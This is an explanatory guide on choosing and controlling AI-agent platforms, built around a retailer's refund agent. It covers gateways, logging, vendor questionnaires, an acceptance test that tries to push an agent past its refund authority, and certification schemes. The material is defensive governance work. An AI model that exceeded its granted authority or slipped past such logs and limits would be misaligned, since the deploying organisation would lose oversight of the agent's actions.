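MSD confines some agents to a single product because each vendor has tested its agent in its own environment, but probably not in every combination with other companies' software. The standards for connecting such systems are also immature. A confined agent can still do approved work, and its errors are less likely to spread. For its most autonomous agents, MSD is building policy checks into its AI gateway.

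The retailer could run an agent inside its customer support software to read complaints and draft replies, without giving it a credential for the payment service. A clerk, or a fixed workflow with its own checks, would transfer the approved refund. Because the agent would never make a payment, nobody would need to reconstruct one from three vendors' logs.

Confinement doesn't make the agent accountable within its own product. The support software may hold thousands of addresses, and the agent could still put one customer's address in a reply to another. If the vendor keeps no usable log, the retailer can't find out how that happened. Confinement also makes the agent less useful, because it was meant to read orders, pay refunds and write emails without a clerk. MSD's case study describes a sensible policy but gives no figures for incidents or lost productivity.

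### When to add, confine or refuse

Adding controls is reasonable when the retailer can force every consequential action through a point it controls, and the platform identifies the agent and the person it represents. The refund agent meets this test if the payment service and the mail system accept requests only from the gateway and refuse them when the log is unavailable. The retailer can then tolerate some gaps in the record of the agent's internal steps. It might never learn why the model swapped two digits, but it can establish what the agent did and who authorised it.

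If the platform doesn't expose enough for this, confinement is the better choice, provided the agent is still useful within one product and mistakes there are tolerable. In the coverage example, the 100 actions by vendor-hosted sub-agents might consist of sorting complaints by topic. The retailer could let the sub-agents continue with an exported log and no access to payments or outgoing email.

If the same sub-agents send emails to customers, and the vendor offers neither a way to hold the messages nor a record of who requested them, the retailer should not use them for that task. A gateway elsewhere won't stop these emails, and nobody can recall them once they are sent. For opaque outside agents, IMDA advises asking for tightly limited keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access. If these are missing, it suggests considering another product, building one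 in-house or giving the agent a narrower job.

The retailer may also have to refuse some connections with other companies' agents. It can log the messages it exchanges with a courier's agent, but it can't install a gateway inside the courier's system, a limit that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also stresses. It can reasonably let that agent schedule the collection of a broken lamp, because either company can cancel the collection. It shouldn't let a message from the agent trigger a refund unless the retailer's own payment service checks the order first.

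## How should an organisation choose a platform?

The retailer should start with what the refund agent will be allowed to do, though vendors tend to start with what their platform can do. This order matters because a missing feature that is harmless for one agent can rule out a platform for another. For example, a platform that can't hold an email before sending it is fine for an agent that only reads orders.

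IMDA lists factors that make an agent's mistakes more serious, such as access to sensitive data, the ability to change records, and actions that are hard to reverse. Complex tasks and exposure to outside systems make mistakes more likely. IMDA adds that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent, so some buyers may not need an agent platform.

The retailer can write the agent's authority on one page. *Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), calls this authority the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, data, tools, limits and approvals within which an agent may work. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents. It sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally.

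AIUC also suggests measuring how much and how fast an agent can pay, and how long staff need to detect and contain an error. An agent that can make six $10,000 payments a minute can pay out $300,000 by mistake if staff need five minutes to stop it. The refund agent can't pay out more than $2,000 in a day, however slowly staff react.

The retailer can then separate conditions from qualities. A condition is something that must be in place before the agent gets this authority, such as a refund limit that holds whatever the model writes. Price, speed and dashboard layout are qualities, and they matter only when comparing platforms that meet every condition. The platform doesn't have to meet each condition alone. For example, the retailer's own payment service can enforce the refund limit.

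### Why an average misleads

Suppose the retailer scores two platforms from 0 to 5 on each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 5 | 3 |
| Logging | 5 | 3 |
| Audit | 5 | 3 |
| Assigned responsibility | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3 |

Platform A has the highest average score, but it scored zero on responsibility because all agents and staff share one account. The retailer can't tell who paid any of the 2,000 daily refunds, however good the platform's log and search tools are.

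Weighting the scores doesn't solve this. If responsibility has weight *w* and the other three mechanisms share the rest, Platform A scores 5(1 − *w*) and Platform B still scores 3, so Platform B wins only if *w* is above 40%. Another platform might score zero on logging or permissions instead, and the retailer can't give each of the four mechanisms more than 40% of the weight.

Multiplying the scores rules out a platform that scores zero on any criterion, but a generous assessor might give Platform A one point instead of zero because its vendor plans to add separate accounts. Platform A would then score 5 × 5 × 5 × 1 = 125, against 81 for Platform B.

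The retailer can avoid the problem by setting a separate minimum for each mechanism, as Nian and colleagues do for their measures of a log. If the refund agent needs at least a 4 for logging, neither platform qualifies as it stands.

### What to ask a vendor

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions about an agent system's records. They intended it for research papers, benchmarks, agent frameworks and collections of add-on skills, but it also works as a questionnaire for vendors. The first six questions below come from the card, and the last six cover other matters a buyer has to settle.

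| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the platform record? | The raw log of one test refund, with full inputs and results |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Entries for a blocked attempt, a retry and an approval |
| Which policies can software check from the log? | A decision on each of the retailer's own refund rules |
| What chain of responsibility does it preserve? | One email traced from the sub-agent back to the refunds manager |
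| What protects the log from changes? | A verification tool that detects an altered copy |
| What happens if logs are missing? | A written procedure that names the other systems holding evidence |
| Can the retailer export the log in an open format? | A file that opens without the vendor's software |
| How long does the vendor keep it? | The retention setting on the plan the retailer would buy |
| What happens when logging fails? | A demonstration in which payments stop |
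| Does the vendor announce model changes? | Past notices with dates, and a way to stay on the old version for a while |
| What can the retailer get after an incident? | A trial request for one run's complete records |
| What happens when the contract ends? | An export that the retailer can still verify after its account closes |

If the retailer can verify the log's signatures only through the vendor's website, it loses that ability when it leaves the vendor. It should therefore get the public keys and the instructions for using them at the start.

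Nian and colleagues fill in a partial card for Aegis, the call-checking tool. The card lists the tool's weaknesses, including that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs, so a buyer can plan around them. The card is meant to rule out ambiguous answers, such as a promise of "comprehensive logging" with no list of fields.

If a vendor offers the model's written reasoning as an audit trail, the retailer shouldn't count it as a record of actions. AIUC gave the FSB similar advice.

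The question about model changes should also cover changes to safety settings, standing instructions, connected tools, permissions and hosting, all of which are on AIUC's list of changes that may call for reassessment. A vendor could announce every new model and still change the standing instructions without telling anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also refer buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components. With such a list, the retailer can check whether a newly reported flaw affects its platform.

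### A half-day acceptance test

The retailer can check many of these answers in one morning, using a test copy of the platform and invented orders. It should write down what counts as a pass before it starts.

| Time | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Request a $140 refund without approval, first through the agent and then by calling the payment tool directly | The payment service refuses the direct call, and the agent doesn't get the refund paid |
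| 9:30 | Let the agent start a permitted refund, then withdraw its permission to pay before it requests the payment | The payment fails |
| 10:00 | Have a sub-agent send the confirmation email, then request a refund with the sub-agent's credential | The email goes out and the refund fails |
| 10:30 | Stop the agent while a refund awaits approval and an email is on hold | Neither goes out, and the sub-agent stops too |
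| 11:00 | Give the exported logs to somebody uninvolved | By 1:00, that person can explain every action |

If the model politely declines to pay $140, that alone isn't a pass, because it might agree the next day.

The second test identifies platforms that check permission once and then rely on the stored answer. A tester can make time for it by slowing the invented order database for two minutes. If the payment goes through, the tester should repeat the attempt until it fails and record the delay. If a platform takes 20 minutes to apply a permission change, an attacker could also keep using the old permission for that long.

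Before the last test, the testers write down what happened. The uninvolved person then gets the exported files, the retailer's policies and the public keys, but no login to the platform and no help from the testers. That person has to establish what each agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who authorised it. If they get eleven facts right but can't tell who authorised a refund, the platform fails, for the same reason that Platform A did.

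The testers should also hand over a second copy in which they have changed one amount and deleted the last entry. A verification tool should detect the changed amount. The reader will probably need a checkpoint from outside the platform to notice the deletion.

AIUC describes a similar test for financial firms, in which an assessor tries to make an agent exceed its authority over refunds. The assessor records the pass criteria, the findings, the repairs and the retest, but the firm decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The retailer should also make this decision itself.

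A morning's test is too short to measure how often the agent picks the wrong order, so the retailer still needs the staged trial. It should also repeat the test after any major change to the platform.

### What certificates examine

Many vendors will answer some of these questions with a certificate or an auditor's report. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the three a buyer is most likely to see.

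| Scheme | What it examines | Who oversees it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's general controls over its service | AICPA, the American accountants' institute | Risks specific to agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the vendor manages AI across the organisation | Accredited certification bodies | How a particular agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and tests for a particular agent | AIUC, which also accredits the auditors | How a customer has set that agent up |

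AIUC-1 is the closest match for the refund agent. It requires outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent's tool calls can exceed its authority.

However, a platform could hold the certificate and still lack several mechanisms that the retailer's refund agent needs before its first payment, because those mechanisms are optional. In the July 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its response, a vendor "may" give each agent a unique and verifiable identity. Human approval for sensitive tools is a supplemental control, and real-time intervention is optional. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces an earlier version of the logging requirement, in which logging was mandatory but protection against tampering was supplemental. Auditors could typically accept screenshots as evidence.

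According to Zeltser, the vendor also decides which agent to certify, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Sensiba, an audit firm, begins its AIUC-1 audits by defining the product or agent to assess. A certificate might cover the vendor's support chatbot but not the payment agent that the retailer plans to use.

AIUC's independence is another concern. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. According to Zeltser, Zack Korman, who found the flaw in Copilot's log, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC a good reason to prevent failures that lead to insurance claims, but less reason to worry about a missing log entry or a leaked address that nobody reports.

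BSI audits vendors' policies and operational controls for the AIUC certification scheme, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the certificate as "credible, independent evidence". But AIUC itself told the FSB that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. This admission carries some weight because AIUC has a commercial interest in certification. No certificate can show, for example, that the retailer set its refund limit to $100 rather than $1,000, or that it switched on the log.

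The retailer should treat a certificate as evidence about the vendor. It can ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, which optional controls the vendor chose, and what the latest quarterly retest found. It should then run the acceptance test anyway.

### Terms to put in the contract

The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The periods below are judgements for a business of its size.

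- **Log access:** The vendor supplies the complete records of any run within one working day, to the retailer or its outside auditor, and suspends automatic deletion on request. This continues during a dispute and for a fixed period after the contract ends.
- **Incident notice:** The vendor reports security incidents within 72 hours, and also reports faults in the log. Without the second duty, a customer could rely for months on a log with missing entries, as happened with Copilot.
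- **Changes:** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model, standing instructions, tools or default settings, except for urgent security repairs.
- **Promised features:** Each one has a delivery date and a test it must pass. If the vendor misses the date, the retailer pays less and may leave without a penalty.
- **Liability:** The vendor accepts a higher limit for losses caused by a failed control or a data leak than for an ordinary outage.

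A small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it should then treat them as part of the evidence when comparing platforms. If the terms allow the vendor 30 days to hand over logs, the retailer can't count on getting them in time to investigate a leaked address, so it needs its own copy.

### When a feature is still on the way

If a salesperson says a missing feature will arrive next quarter, the retailer should score it as absent. For example, if the platform only starts protecting its logs in March, the retailer can't rely on them to show what happened in January. The retailer can still buy the platform if it limits the agent's authority until the feature works.

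| Missing feature | Limit until it arrives |
|---|---|
| Approval tied to the exact request | The agent drafts refunds above $100, and a clerk enters them in the payment system |
| Separate identities for sub-agents | No sub-agents |
| Protected log | No payments or emails, unless the retailer can protect a copy itself |
| Reliable stop switch | Read-only access |

These limits cost money, and that cost belongs in any price comparison. Handling 500 refunds a day takes clerks nearly 17 hours in total, so a feature that arrives 90 days late would take up about 1,500 hours of their time. The cost of those hours could easily outweigh a discount.

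When the feature arrives, the retailer should repeat the relevant part of the acceptance test before it relaxes the limit.

### Three buyers

The same method leads to different choices for different buyers.

| | Small firm | Retailer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Read one folder and draft emails | Pay refunds of up to $100 and email customers | Pay suppliers up to $10,000 at a time |
| Conditions | No power to send, no access to other folders, a basic history and an off switch | The full starting set, with logs the retailer can export | The same, plus a signed log, outside checkpoints, live anomaly detection and audit rights |
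| Testing | Half an hour | Half a day, then a staged trial | Several weeks, with reviewers independent of the project |

The small firm might be a letting agency with six employees, who read and send every email themselves. An ordinary office product may well meet the firm's few conditions, in which case it can choose on price and writing quality. An employee tests the product by asking the assistant to send an email and to open the payroll file. Both requests must fail. The firm should also check how the vendor uses and stores tenants' personal data. If an update later lets the assistant send emails by itself, the firm has a different agent and should repeat the exercise.

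Of the two platforms it scored, the retailer rejects Platform A because A's shared account hides who acted and A doesn't pass on any identity that an outside gateway could record. Platform B meets every condition except a protected log, which the vendor has promised for March. The retailer therefore copies each log entry immediately to storage that neither the agent nor the refunds team can change. It then tests whether payments stop when the copying fails. If they do, it can launch the agent on Platform B without waiting for the vendor's protected log.

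The bank has the most to lose and the most guidance. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) was a consultation report, and the FSB's decisions aren't legally binding. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story from October, reported the FSB's view that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. For supplier payments, a trigger based only on the amount would be too weak, since a fraudster could ask for $9,000 to stay below the threshold. The bank could also require approval for any new supplier or changed account number.

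For high-risk uses, AIUC recommends three layers of internal review. The team that wants the agent presents its evidence, a separate function challenges that evidence, and internal audit checks whether the controls work. AIUC would also have the bank bring in outside assessors if, for example, the bank lacks the expertise or the agent has substantial authority. AIUC would benefit from more outside assessments, but the internal layers make sense whether or not the bank buys one.

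Bank of Singapore takes a cautious approach in a case study in IMDA's framework. Its agents read documents such as tax filings and company reports to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and staff make every decision. The bank in the earlier example could similarly let its agent prepare supplier payments and have its existing payment system release them after a person approves. This is closer to the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use agents only for low-risk tasks. If no platform meets the bank's conditions, the bank shouldn't give its agent any payment authority.

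### One integrated platform or separate components?

On an integrated platform, one vendor supplies the agent, its credentials, the approval gates and the log. These parts usually share identifiers and settings, and the retailer has one company to call when something fails. With separate components, the retailer has to make them work together. The number of possible connections rises from one with two components to ten with five, and an update to any component could break several connections.

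On an integrated platform, one fault can affect both an action and the record of it. Suppose the platform's log misses 2% of refunds and the payment service's statement misses 1%. If the faults are independent, about 0.02% of refunds are missing from both, which is one every two and a half days at 2,000 refunds a day. If the same software produces both records, a single fault could remove the same 1% of refunds from each, or 20 a day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against relying on a single security mechanism, and the same advice applies to relying on a single source of evidence.

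Leaving an integrated platform is also harder, because the retailer has to replace the credentials, approval rules and log format at the same time. A vendor that knows this has less reason to keep its prices low or deliver promised features on time.

An integrated product is the better choice for the small firm, because nobody there has time to maintain connections between products. Separate components suit the bank, which has the engineers to run them and good reason to want independent records. The retailer would do best with an integrated platform, but with refund limits set in its own payment service and a second copy of the log kept outside the platform.

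*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises deployers to recognise where their own control ends. The retailer's control ends at the vendor's servers, so the retailer has to keep the refund limits and the agent's records on its own side. This also makes it easier to change vendors, because a new vendor's agent would face the same refund limits from its first day and the retailer would still have the old agent's records.
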